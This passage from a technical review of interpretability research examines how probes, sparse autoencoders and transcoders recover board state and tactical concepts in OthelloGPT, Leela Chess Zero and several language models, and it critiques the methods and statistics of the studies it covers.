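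Labels also helped the researchers recover from the mistake. Li and colleagues could compare linear and nonlinear probes on the same labels, and the gap between 20% and 1.7% showed that the information was present in some unexpected form. Nanda needed to know the board at each move to see what his neuron's activations had in common across turns, and he could then test the new labels within days. Without labels, someone might see a feature fire on black discs half the time and white discs the other half, and conclude that it has no clear meaning.

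An SAE doesn't use labels, and He and colleagues found features such as "f-1 is opponent's piece" without giving the SAE any information about ownership. But a person still had to name the features, and He and colleagues already knew from earlier probing work to look for ownership. Their result shows that a dictionary can contain relative features, but it's weaker evidence that people would recognise them without that prior knowledge.

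The right frame for Othello was also not hard to guess. The game has only two players, the same rules apply to both, and the engineers of LC0 chose the same frame for practical reasons. Other concepts may allow many more descriptions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg imagine a neuron in a physics model whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

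### When the wrong labels work

In Othello, linear probes failed, which was a sign that researchers had the wrong frame. In large language models, linear probes may not always fail when the frame is wrong. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, in which linear probes could read the XOR of two unrelated facts, such as whether a statement is attributed to Alice and whether it contains the word "not". XOR is true when exactly one of the two facts holds. Apart from a change of sign, it is the same operation as the product of m and p.

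If language models store many such products as separate directions, a linear probe for the wrong concept could work well, and the analyst would have no reason to look for a simpler concept. Nobody in that discussion could say for certain why a model would store them. One suggestion is that they arise by accident, because a model computes each of the two facts slightly differently when the other is present.

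The evidence is also mixed. One commenter who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% accuracy on each separate fact but no more than 75% on their XOR. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, and so reach 75%, even if the model has no direction for the XOR. Another commenter reported that Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training. OthelloGPT has about 25 million parameters, so its lack of a linear record of colour is weak evidence of what a model with 13 billion would store.

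## Boards encoded as combinations of square and owner

Labeling each of the 64 squares on an Othello board "mine", "yours" or "empty" gives 192 possible facts, and OthelloGPT has a linear direction for each. A sparse dictionary could in principle list them all. But Othello players think of 64 squares and three possible states, and if the network similarly builds its directions from shared parts, even a perfect list of 192 features would leave out how they are related. The dictionaries that researchers train are rarely that good, partly because merging facts that occur together lowers the sparsity penalty.

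### The price of keeping two facts apart

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are on with strength 1. A dictionary with one feature for each concept rebuilds the activation vector with two strengths of 1, so the L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths, is 2. The vector has length √2 by Pythagoras, so a single merged feature that points along it can rebuild it just as accurately with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41, which lowers the penalty by 29%.

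Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the sparsity penalty may lead SAEs to learn common combinations instead of individual concepts, and so to miss some less common concepts. In Bloom's version of the argument, an SAE might learn one feature for "A and B" and another for "A and B′" instead of a single feature for A.

On an Othello board, every square has a state, so 64 facts hold at once and separate features cost 64. A dictionary could instead divide the board into groups of squares and have one feature for each possible state of a group. A group of g squares has 3ᵍ possible states and costs √g:

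| Squares per feature | Features needed | Active at once | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 22.6 |
| 64 | about 3.4 × 10³⁰ | 1 | 8 |

This assumes that all the directions are perpendicular and equally strong, and that every combination needs a feature. Real boards are less varied because discs of one colour tend to form lines, so a dictionary could omit many combinations and merge more squares than the table indicates. Even if every combination needed a feature, Huben's dictionary of 1,024 features had enough for every state of every pair, and a dictionary of 4,096 has enough for groups of four.

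Some of the compositional features that Du and colleagues say SAEs find may be merged features, which don't show whether the network treats the parts separately.

The L1 argument doesn't fully explain Huben's result, though. His dictionary had about 122 features active at once, nearly twice the 64 that a square-by-square description needs, so a shortage of active features can't be the whole cause. The penalty might still be responsible, because it depends on the total strength of the active features, not on how many there are. But *Alternative sparsity methods* also tried keeping the k largest strengths without penalizing them, and this raised the number of matched facts only from 29 to 34. Merging can still help under that rule, since it frees some of the k places for other information.

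Karvonen and colleagues found that features matched single facts better when the dictionary grew from 4,096 to 8,192 features. If merging were the main problem, the larger dictionary should have matched them less well, because it has room for more combinations.

The L0 of 122 may also have been wrong. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE mixes correlated features when its L0 is too low or too high, and most SAEs researchers use have an L0 that is too low. For OthelloGPT, the right L0 would presumably be 64 for the board plus an unknown number of features that the network uses for legal moves and everything else.

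### Multiplying squares by states

Any plain list of features is limited in what it can express, regardless of what SAEs find in practice. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) start from the usual picture of an activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. They point out that such a sum represents an unordered set well, since it records which features are present, but it doesn't record how they relate to each other.

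*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of a network that has to reverse a sequence of numbers. If the network stored 2, 1, 7 as the sum of directions for "2", "1" and "7", it would get the same vector for 2, 7, 1. One remedy is a separate feature for each combination of number and position, such as "1 in second place". The 192 Othello facts are combinations of this kind. The list is short enough to be practical, but nothing in it indicates that "mine on f3" and "mine on g3" share an owner.

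A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, builds the combinations by multiplication. Each square s has a vector r_s, called its role, and each state has a vector f, called a filler. The code for "square s is in state y" is the outer product r_s f_yᵀ, a table in which each entry is one number from r_s times one number from f_y. Adding up the tables for all the squares gives the board:

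B = Σ_s r_s f_y(s)ᵀ

On a board with only two squares, a1 could have the vector (1, 0) and b1 the vector (0, 1), with (1, 1) for "mine", (1, −1) for "yours" and (−1, 0) for "empty". If a1 is mine and b1 is empty, the table B has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying B by the vector for a1 picks out the row (1, 1). The dot product of this row with each state's vector is 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty", so a1 is read as "mine", the state with the highest score.

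The table can be written as one list, (1, 1, −1, 0), which is an ordinary activation vector. The fact "a1 is mine" always contributes (1, 1, 0, 0), whatever is on b1, so each combination of square and state still has a fixed direction that a linear probe can read. A tensor product representation is a special kind of linear code, so finding one wouldn't contradict the earlier results with linear probes.

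The shared parts can be invisible in a dictionary even if it contains every one of these directions. The dot product of two of them is

(r_s f_yᵀ) · (r_t f_zᵀ) = (r_s · r_t)(f_y · f_z)

If the vectors for squares a1 and b1 are perpendicular, the directions for "mine on a1" and "mine on b1" are also perpendicular, as if the two features were unrelated. Comparing all the directions in the dictionary would therefore not reveal that these features share "mine".

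### A probe made of shared parts

Lee and colleagues looked for this structure in OthelloGPT by training a probe that is forced to use it. The probe learns one vector for each of the 64 squares, one for each of the three states, and a linear map M that turns the network's 512 activations into a table B. Its score for square s being in state c is

ℓ_s,c = r_sᵀ B f_c

and it predicts the state with the highest score. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe classified 99% of squares correctly from the activations of layer 7, as ordinary linear probes do. It has 56,582 learned numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes.

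Two numbers are enough to distinguish a square's three states because the prediction depends only on the differences between the three scores. In the trained probe, one axis separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

The same reasoning makes the saving less impressive, because an ordinary linear probe could also use two directions per square, which would take 128 × 512 = 65,536 numbers. Most of the reduction from 98,304 therefore comes from dropping a redundant third direction, and the shared parts account for only the last 9,000 or so.

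Lee and colleagues also checked whether any compression method would do as well as the factored probe. Truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) approximates all 192 probe directions as mixtures of k shared ones, ignoring which square or state each belongs to. At k = 80, where it has about as many parameters as the factored probe, its accuracy was only 85%. It did not reach 99% until k = 120, where it has about 50% more parameters.

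This is decent evidence that dividing the directions into squares and states suits them better than generic compression does. But the comparison favours the factored probe, because Lee and colleagues trained it for accuracy, while SVD only approximates existing probes. Small errors in a direction may affect classification a lot or not at all. A compressed probe trained directly for accuracy would be a stronger baseline.

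### Does the probe recover the shape of the board?

The probe was given no information about which squares are next to each other. But when Lee and colleagues looked up the most similar vectors for each square, about 60% belonged to its neighbours on the board. Most of the others belonged to squares in the same row, column or diagonal.

Some of this could come from the games, because nearby squares tend to be in related states, or from the design of the probe. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two control probes. For one, they kept the real boards but replaced OthelloGPT's activations with a sum of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state. For the other, they used boards on which every square had a random state. Both controls reached 99% accuracy on their own data. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in similarity between squares depends on how many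 rows and columns apart they are:

| Probe | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real boards, random vectors | 0.24 |
| Random boards | 0.03 |

The statistics of real games thus produce a good part of the effect by themselves, but OthelloGPT's activations add to it.

The value of 0.54 is less informative than its difference from the controls, because the network's activations don't determine the shape on their own. Multiplying every square's vector by the same invertible matrix, and changing M to cancel it, changes the similarities between squares but leaves the probe's predictions exactly the same. The shape therefore depends partly on which solution training reaches.

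Another version of the probe has separate vectors for the eight rows and eight columns, so that a square is itself a combination. It was also nearly perfect, but with 65,670 parameters it is large enough to give every square its own entry in the table. Lee and colleagues explain that it then just rewrites the ordinary linear probes in another form. The same is true of the simpler probe when each square has 64 numbers. Only versions with less capacity than these have to compress anything.

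### Edits that work either way

To test whether OthelloGPT uses this information, Lee and colleagues edited the table B. They replaced one square's contribution with the contribution for a different state, translated the change back into the network's activations, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the network made almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once.

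Ordinary probe directions worked just as well. Both kinds of edit were tried at a range of strengths in every position, which probably improved both results. The edits confirm that the board information affects play, but they can't show whether the network stores a list of 192 facts or builds them from parts.

Comparing directions also cannot distinguish the factored probe from the linear probes that the researchers had trained separately. Multiplying out the factored probe gives one direction for each combination of square and state, and these closely match the linear probes. The match is nearly perfect with 64 numbers per square, as one would expect, and still very close with 56.

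Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or has separate components for squares and owners. Linear directions describe the board well, but the factored probe adds a relationship between those directions that a flat dictionary leaves out.

Finding this relationship also required knowing the board's structure in advance. The researchers built the probe around 64 squares with three possible states each, while an SAE is trained without that information. For a network whose concepts are unknown, researchers would first have to guess the right roles and fillers.

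There is still good reason to suspect that OthelloGPT uses shared parts. "Mine" and "yours" swap after every ordinary turn. In a factored code, a network could make this swap by reversing one axis, using the same operation for every square. With 192 unrelated directions, it would need to learn the swap separately for each square. He and colleagues have already found an attention head that reverses the ownership of several discs. If its weights apply the same reversal on all squares, that would be better evidence of shared parts than a probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues leave the connection with the network's mechanisms to future work.

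### When familiar concepts meet in a new combination

A dictionary of merged features may do well on its training data but fail when the same concepts occur in a new combination. Suppose three concepts have perpendicular directions, and the training data contain only the first with the second and the second with the third. One merged feature for each pair can reconstruct all the training data, with a sparsity penalty of 1.41 compared with 2 for separate features.

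Now suppose the first concept appears with the third. Each merged feature also includes the second concept, which is absent. The dictionary's best reconstruction uses both features weakly and captures only a third of the vector's squared length. A dictionary with a separate feature for each concept could reconstruct the vector exactly.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on withheld combinations like this one, using artificial activations that pack up to 10,000 concepts into fewer dimensions. They trained a simple classifier on the SAE's features to detect whether one concept was present at more than half strength. In the training data, the classifier could rely on other concepts that usually accompany that concept, but this shortcut failed on the new combinations.

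An SAE can fail here because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder picks the wrong strengths. To separate these causes, the researchers used FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse strengths for each input. With the true directions, FISTA reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations at every size they tried, so the problem is solvable. With the SAE's directions, it did hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder, and they conclude that the learned dictionary is the main obstacle. More training data didn't close the gap.

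Other ways of learning a dictionary have trouble too. A classical method that uses FISTA during training reached 92% on new combinations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. But with 5,000 concepts it learned poor directions, whose average cosine similarity to the true ones was only about 0.25.

All of these experiments have more concepts than dimensions, so how far the result applies to a board game depends on whether its network does too. The state of an Othello board needs only 128 of OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions, so its directions don't have to overlap. The result is more relevant to chess, where there are 768 possible facts about which piece is on which square and the networks also have 512 dimensions.

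Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested real language models on eight text-classification tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on an SAE's features averaged 94.6%, those trained on the classical dictionary 95.8%, and those trained directly on the activations 95.6%. The researchers expected this order from their results on artificial data, but the differences are small. The tasks also don't test new combinations of concepts, and the researchers note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural language.

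Othello would be a good setting for the missing test. A program could remove every position in which, for example, f3 and f4 are both "mine" from an SAE's training data, then check whether the SAE's features still identify the two discs when they appear together. The network itself could train on all the games, so any failure would be due to the dictionary.

### Dogs and labradors

Merging is especially hard to avoid when one concept includes another. Suppose a dictionary has perpendicular features for "dog" and "labrador". Both fire on a labrador, giving a sparsity penalty of 2. If we replace the "labrador" feature with a merged one for "dog and labrador", the penalty falls to 1.41 for labradors and stays at 1 for other dogs. No input gets worse, because every labrador is a dog. If the two concepts were independent, the same replacement would do worse on every input that contains only the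 replaced concept.

Dorrell (2026) proves a more general result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*. If training has reached an optimum, no feature fires only when another feature is on, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. For example, the dictionary must either split "dog" into mutually exclusive categories or have the "dog" feature stop firing on labradors, which is called absorption.

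An Othello square has this kind of hierarchy, because a disc can be mine only if the square is occupied. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have separate features for "f3 is occupied" and "f3 is mine", although the axes that Lee and colleagues found divide the information in exactly this way. The dictionary would need mutually exclusive features, such as "mine", "yours" and "empty". A researcher who looked for an occupied-square feature and found none would learn nothing about the network.

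Separate features for different squares don't have this problem. A disc on f3 can be mine whatever the state of f4, so neither feature depends on the other. Dorrell's conditions therefore don't seem to rule out the simple list of 192 features, but they don't guarantee it, because they are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. If the dictionary can be any size, the best one has a feature for every data point. For Othello, each feature would then stand for an entire board, as in the last row of the table above.

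The theory describes an idealised dictionary, without the restrictions that a real SAE's encoder adds. Dorrell tested it on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the rule held for language too, but only on text similar to the SAE's training data. About 3,700 active features form 14 million pairs, and none of these pairs broke the rule on the kind of web text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words is rare in English but fires so widely in French that another feature never fires without it.

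### Who did what to whom

In one respect, language should be harder for a flat dictionary than Othello. Othello has only 192 combinations of square and state, but almost any noun can be the subject or object of a sentence, and clauses can contain other clauses. Zhang and McCoy call the number of features needed for every combination of word and grammatical position "hopelessly large". But a sentence uses very few of these combinations at once, so a dictionary is under less pressure to merge them than on a board where all 64 squares matter.

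Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, to test whether language models have a role-and-filler structure. They fitted a tensor product representation to the activations at the full stop. It explained over 60% of the variance in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, and over 90% in models designed to represent whole sentences.

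But a good fit doesn't show that the models share parts between combinations. A flat list with a separate direction for each combination, such as "actor as subject" or "actor as object", would fit at least as well, because the factored version is a special case of it. Lee and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing their probe with a generic compression, and a similar comparison would help here.

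*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly what a flat list of concepts can leave out. A list containing "model", "user" and "deceive" doesn't show whether the model means to deceive its user or the user means to deceive the model. The researchers used sentences in which two people swap roles, and varied the word order and grammar so that neither revealed the roles. In three language models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes on the full activations almost perfectly identified who had acted on whom.

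They then described the same activations with a sparse dictionary that has one direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. Probes trained on this description identified the roles at close to chance, and less accurately than probes trained on a random subspace of the same size. The network's activations contained the information in linear form, but the sparse description had lost it.

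This dictionary wasn't an SAE, and its directions came from single words, so it had no entry for "doctor as the one who acts". It also covers only 6–7% of the variance in the activations. An SAE might learn features for common combinations of person and role, as SAEs do for squares and owners in Othello, but it would probably miss most of the rare ones.

SAEs for language models do learn some combinations. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a modified SAE with 30,720 features on Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that depend on broader "parent" features. Of the 7,091 features with a parent, 1,670 (24%) depended on more than one. The modified training encourages such relationships, but the share was already 25% when refinement began.

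One of these features responds to mentions of an appellant in a lawsuit. Its parents respond to phrases about appeals, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to parties in litigation. All three parents were active in 442 of the 484 places where the feature fired, and the feature fired in 442 of the 448 places where all three were active together. It therefore marks the combination of its parents almost exactly, much like the chess feature for a knight on f3 with a pawn on e4. However, a reader can recognise the legal combination as a named concept, whereas few combinations of discs have names.

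Shen and colleagues also found that training an SAE differently can reduce absorption. On a standard test, the absorption score was 51 for an ordinary SAE and 9 for theirs, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. Much of the splitting in ordinary dictionaries therefore comes from how researchers train them rather than from the language model.

Finally, a network may encode some relationships in how strongly features fire rather than in which ones fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studies a toy transformer that copies two symbols in order. The network has no separate feature for the order and represents it by the relative strength of the two symbols' features. SAEs trained on this network learned features whose strength, not just whether they are on or off, corresponds to the order. The coverage score for board games would miss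 such a code because it reduces every strength to on or off before comparing it with the facts about the board.

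## Whether features stay clear for tactics and in deeper layers

Most of the concepts discussed so far describe what is on the board. To choose a good move, a network also has to work out what the pieces can do, such as which squares a rook defends or whether a capture gives checkmate. Karvonen and colleagues got much lower scores for forks and pins than for piece positions, but they trained dictionaries on only one layer of each network, so their results can't show whether features become less clear closer to the output.

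Two studies from 2026 examine every layer, one in a small Othello network that has learned only the rules and the other in Leela Chess Zero (LC0).

### Every layer of a small Othello network

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer transformer with 128-entry activation vectors on about 5.7 million games of random legal moves on a 6×6 board. In a position with k legal moves, on average 99.62% of the network's top k predictions were legal.

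Zhang then trained a transcoder and an SAE for each layer, each with 8,192 features. Putting any one of these dictionaries into the network left its accuracy between 99.3% and 99.6%.

To find out what the features mean, Zhang defined about 700 yes-or-no facts that a program can compute, such as which squares hold discs, which discs have just flipped and where the last six moves were. For each feature, a decision tree predicts whether the feature is active by checking up to ten of these facts. The tree's F1 score measures how well it predicts. For example, the rule "nobody has played on square 8" predicts when one SAE feature in layer 0 (the first layer) is active, with an F1 of 1.

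This table gives the share of features whose trees pass two different F1 thresholds, along with the average number of active features (L0):

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Transcoder L0 | SAE, F1 > 0.99 | SAE, F1 > 0.90 | SAE L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 13.6 | 35.8% | 50.2% | 29.7 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 10.3 | 28.2% | 61.1% | 45.4 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 16.8 | 20.7% | 63.8% | 37.4 |
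| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 19.2 | 15.4% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 29.9 | 10.2% | 59.1% | 22.9 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 227.9 | 6.8% | 43.3% | 256.1 |

Zhang also tested whether the network uses some of the well-described features. In one position, a player had just moved to square 32. Zhang swapped the strengths of two transcoder features in layer 0, "the move was 32" and "the move was 18". The probability of the two replies legal only after a move to 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while the probability of the reply legal only after a move to 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

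This is a clean result, but all six of Zhang's interventions use the same game, and none involves layer 5. They show that some clear features matter, but we can't infer from them what the unclear ones do.

### How steep is the decline?

Zhang reports that interpretability falls steadily with depth, based on the 0.99 threshold. But at 0.90, the transcoder's share drops until layer 3 and then recovers, while the SAE's share is highest in the middle of the network.

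Zhang could also analyse far more SAE features in layer 5, the last layer, than in layer 0 (4,108 compared with 617). Layer 5 therefore has more SAE features above 0.99 (280 compared with 221), even though they make up a much smaller share of the features analysed.

A threshold of 0.99 excludes some features that most people would call clear. For example, one transcoder feature in layer 4 fits the rule "square 8 holds an opponent's disc" with an F1 of 0.959, so it doesn't count towards the 4.1%.

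On the other hand, 0.90 may be too high. Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive, and on such a sample a tree that always predicts "active" has an F1 of 0.67. As with the automated scores for language features, a balanced sample also inflates the scores of descriptions of rare features. If a feature is active in 1% of positions, a tree that is right on 99% of active positions and 99% of inactive ones has an F1 of 0.99 on the sample but only 0.66 on ordinary positions.

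Zhang says most of the layer 5 features above 0.90 have deep, complicated trees that people can't really understand. So the recovery in the last layer probably doesn't mean that its features are easy to read.

Zhang also removed the least active transcoder features from each layer until removing more would have lowered accuracy below about 99.5%. Layer 0 needed 291 features, and 150 of them had an F1 above 0.99. Layer 5 needed 800, of which 494 had an F1 above 0.90 but only two exceeded 0.99. Useless extra features in the last layer therefore can't be the only reason for the decline at the strict threshold.

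Still, the decline looks more dramatic than it is because the starting point is so high. Many of the clearest features in layer 0 only restate the list of moves, such as "nobody has played on square 8", so the network didn't have to work them out.

### Does high accuracy put the blame on the network?

When an SAE for a language model has unclear features, researchers can't easily tell whether the cause is the model's representation or a bad SAE. Zhang argues that the Othello dictionaries avoid this problem because the network plays almost as accurately with them as without them, so any unclear features must reflect the network's own representation.

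This doesn't follow, partly because of how Zhang trained the dictionaries. The training objective rewards correct next-move predictions and few active features, but has no term for reconstructing the activations. A dictionary could therefore produce the right moves in a different way from the network. The transcoders are large enough to do this, since each has 8,192 features and the MLP it replaces has only 512 neurons.

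The accuracy measure also doesn't reflect how much probability each move gets, and an average may not show mistakes in particular positions. In one of Zhang's tests, the model assigned legal moves a total probability of only 75.1%. Removing one layer 1 feature raised this to 91.4%.

Even perfect reconstruction would not show whether a dictionary's features are interpretable, because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, including one with a separate feature for every possible board.

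The last layer gives a more specific reason for doubt, because its SAE uses 256 active features to represent a vector with only 128 entries. This SAE only has to preserve the network's choice of moves. It could have one feature for each possible move, active whenever that move is legal. There are at most 32 squares to play on, so a few dozen features should be nearly enough, and each would be easy to describe.

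If that is right, training missed a much sparser and clearer dictionary. Zhang used the same sparsity coefficient for every layer and reports that changing it had almost no effect, so we don't know what a method with better control over sparsity would find.

### Neurons that follow short rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also uses decision trees, but applies them directly to neurons in the original 8×8 network. For each prediction, a tree can check only four of 320 facts about the state of each square, the last move and the discs it flipped. The trees explain more than 70% of the variance (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

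These neurons are most common in layers 5 and 6 of the eight layers (numbered from 0), so they don't become steadily rarer with depth. This makes sense because these layers compute which moves are legal, and a typical neuron there fires when discs along a certain diagonal make a move possible. The researchers left layer 7 out of their interventions on whole layers because simple rules don't explain it well, so in this network too the last layer seems to be the hardest to describe.

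In one of these interventions, the researchers replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they replaced the same neurons with their average activations, performance fell sharply.

They also tested the rules in more detail. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose rules match the first pattern, then compared positions containing only the first pattern with positions containing only the second.

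The probability of the move fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when it depended on the first pattern, and by 3.1 points when it depended on the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases for the first pattern and 1.5% for the second. The rules therefore describe something real, but the network must have other ways of recognising most of these moves.

If nearly half of the neurons in a layer follow short rules, it's not obvious what a dictionary adds. Zhang says trees for raw neurons reach an R² of only about 0.8, because neurons mix several concepts, whereas trees for dictionary features can reach an F1 above 0.99.

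These numbers aren't comparable. R² measures how well a tree predicts the exact strength of a neuron, while F1 measures only how well it predicts whether a feature is on or off. Zhang's trees could also use more tests, chosen from a list about twice as long, and the board was smaller. The obvious control is to fit the same trees to the 512 neurons in each of Zhang's own MLPs, but the thesis does not report this.

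### Tactical features in a chess engine

The best evidence that dictionaries improve on neurons comes from chess. Lin and colleagues studied a 15-layer version of LC0, which represents each square with a separate vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained transcoders for its MLPs and a second kind of dictionary for its attention layers. Each attention feature collects a single number from other squares and writes it along one direction, so researchers can see which squares the information came from. Both kinds of dictionary have 16,384 features per layer, 30 of which are active on each square.

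The three chess players who rated the features didn't know which kind they were looking at. Attention features averaged 3.73 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 4.15 for transcoder features and 2.05 for neurons. The players also rated how complex the features seemed, averaging 2.54 for attention features, 2.25 for transcoder features and 1.45 for neurons. So the dictionary features seemed clearer than neurons even though they stood for more complicated things, but a panel of three is small.

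Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for some of the features and checked them by program. The F1 scores here follow from their precision and recall:

| What the rule tests | Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% | 0.92 |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 8 | 98.7% | 85.8% | 0.92 |
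| An exchange of queens | 5 | 74.6% | 49.5% | 0.60 |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| A check from the opponent's rook or queen within two moves | 8 | 98.3% | 39.5% | 0.56 |
| A square where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% | 0.69 |
| Capturing a pawn with check, or capturing the queen | 13 | 74.0% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% | 0.88 |

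Across the features classed as complex tactics, precision ranges from 64.5% to 98.3% and recall from 7.7% to 75.2%. These scores are far below those for single pieces, though the perfect knight detector in layer 0 may only copy LC0's input.

Lin and colleagues chose these features by hand, so the table can't establish a trend with depth. It does suggest that scores depend on more than depth, since the layer 1 feature for mating threats scores badly and the last-layer feature for the destination square scores well.

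They attribute the low recall mainly to rules that are broader than the features; for example, a feature might respond to only one type of mating threat. They attribute some of the low precision to weak activity on irrelevant squares, which their test counts as an error. Both explanations are plausible, but some labels may also be wrong or overstated. They call the layer 13 feature with 64.5% precision a "checkmate target", although the rule tests only for check.

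The recall scores could also be too high. Lin and colleagues based them on up to 1,000 activations of each feature. If they looked only at positions where the feature was active somewhere on the board, they would have left out positions where the concept was present but the feature was not active at all.

Checking more features would require more descriptions, and Lin and colleagues say that language models "still struggle to produce reliable interpretations" of the features, even when given the board and the active squares. They also found that many features are easier to understand as part of a chain of features than on their own, which suggests that scores for isolated features miss some of what a person could learn.

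### A checkmate that the engine undervalues

Lin and colleagues' main example is the position described earlier, where White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. LC0 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than a pawn capture on g7 (35.8%) and slightly higher than a queen capture on d7 (26.1%).

The queen is safe on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects that square. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry this information from d3 to h7. Their directions are very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, compared with an average of 0.17 for random pairs. Lin and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition because features in several layers have the same function.

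Cutting the connection from d3 to h7 in all three features lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. But subtracting a contribution once already removes it, so subtracting it twice pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The smaller effect is therefore a better guide to how much the network depends on these features.

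All three features are clear in the sense that each has a sensible description, but none is the only feature for the bishop's protection of h7. A researcher who removed just one and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the bishop.

In the same example, the evidence for a simple feature is much better than the evidence for a tactical explanation. Removing White's pawn from g2 raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the layer 0 feature that detects it has almost the same effect, raising the probability to 90.6%.

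It's less clear why a pawn on g2 should matter. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn feature represents security and makes the network less likely to find a quick win. Their evidence is that switching off this feature weakens a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed the queen-exchange feature directly, at double strength, the mating move gained only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 when they switched off the pawn feature. Their explanation may be partly right, but most of the effect must come from something else.

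The same network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, so its reasoning in this rare failure may not be typical. In another example, LC0 correctly sacrifices a knight to force mate in two. Features for the rook's mating move on h4 are already active when the network chooses the sacrifice, which suggests that it takes the follow-up into account. But the researchers selected all of these examples, so they don't show how often such explanations work.

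### Missing words or a crowded code?

There are two main explanations for why features get harder to describe. Researchers may run out of suitable concepts, so clear features look unclear. Or the network's representation may stop being sparse, so no dictionary with only a few active features can describe it.

The first explanation fits most of Zhang's network better. Between layers 1 and 4, the descriptions get worse even though the code becomes sparser. The share of SAE features above 0.99 falls from 28.2% to 10.2%, while L0 falls from 45.4 to 22.9. In the last layer, however, L0 jumps about tenfold, so density could well be part of the problem there.

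Zhang also blames the list of facts. When a single tree failed to reach an F1 of 0.90, Zhang tried a random forest, which combines 100 trees. Success with the forest would mean that the facts were sufficient but one tree was too limited to use them. Both methods failed for 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of SAE features, and Zhang concludes that the list lacks the facts needed to describe these features.

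The true share may be higher. This comparison implies that single trees failed for about 28% of SAE features, but the results for individual layers put half of these features at or below 0.90. Zhang doesn't explain the difference. A forest's failure also doesn't show that a suitable description exists, because a forest would also fail on a feature that mixes unrelated things.

But the list, which includes counts and the spatial distribution of legal moves, apparently has no separate fact for whether each square is a legal move. The last layers have to compute this for every square. A tree would have to work it out from the discs, which can take many checks because a move can be legal in any of eight directions.

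Other results suggest that deep layers do represent properties that are easy to name. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 5 of the original OthelloGPT, using games with illegal moves inserted. The probes could detect whether a move was legal and whether an illegal move was on an occupied square, failed to trap any discs, or would have been legal only for the other player. A list of features that covers only the discs on the board would miss these properties.

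In chess, Jiao and colleagues found that linear probes could read 172 concepts from Maia-2, including forks and pins, with an average accuracy of about 96%. This may not be much better than the F1 of 0.67 that Karvonen and colleagues' probes reached for pins, because Jiao and colleagues used balanced samples. If only 5% of ordinary positions contained a pin, 96% accuracy both on positions with a pin and on those without would give an F1 of about 0.71.

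Steering provides better evidence that dictionary features capture something tactical. When Jiao and colleagues amplified the features for the relevant concept, the share of moves that failed to address it fell from 93.7% to 48.6%. Amplifying random features reduced it only to 83.8%. However, 128 of the 172 concepts are simply cases where a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders, and none involves planning several moves ahead.

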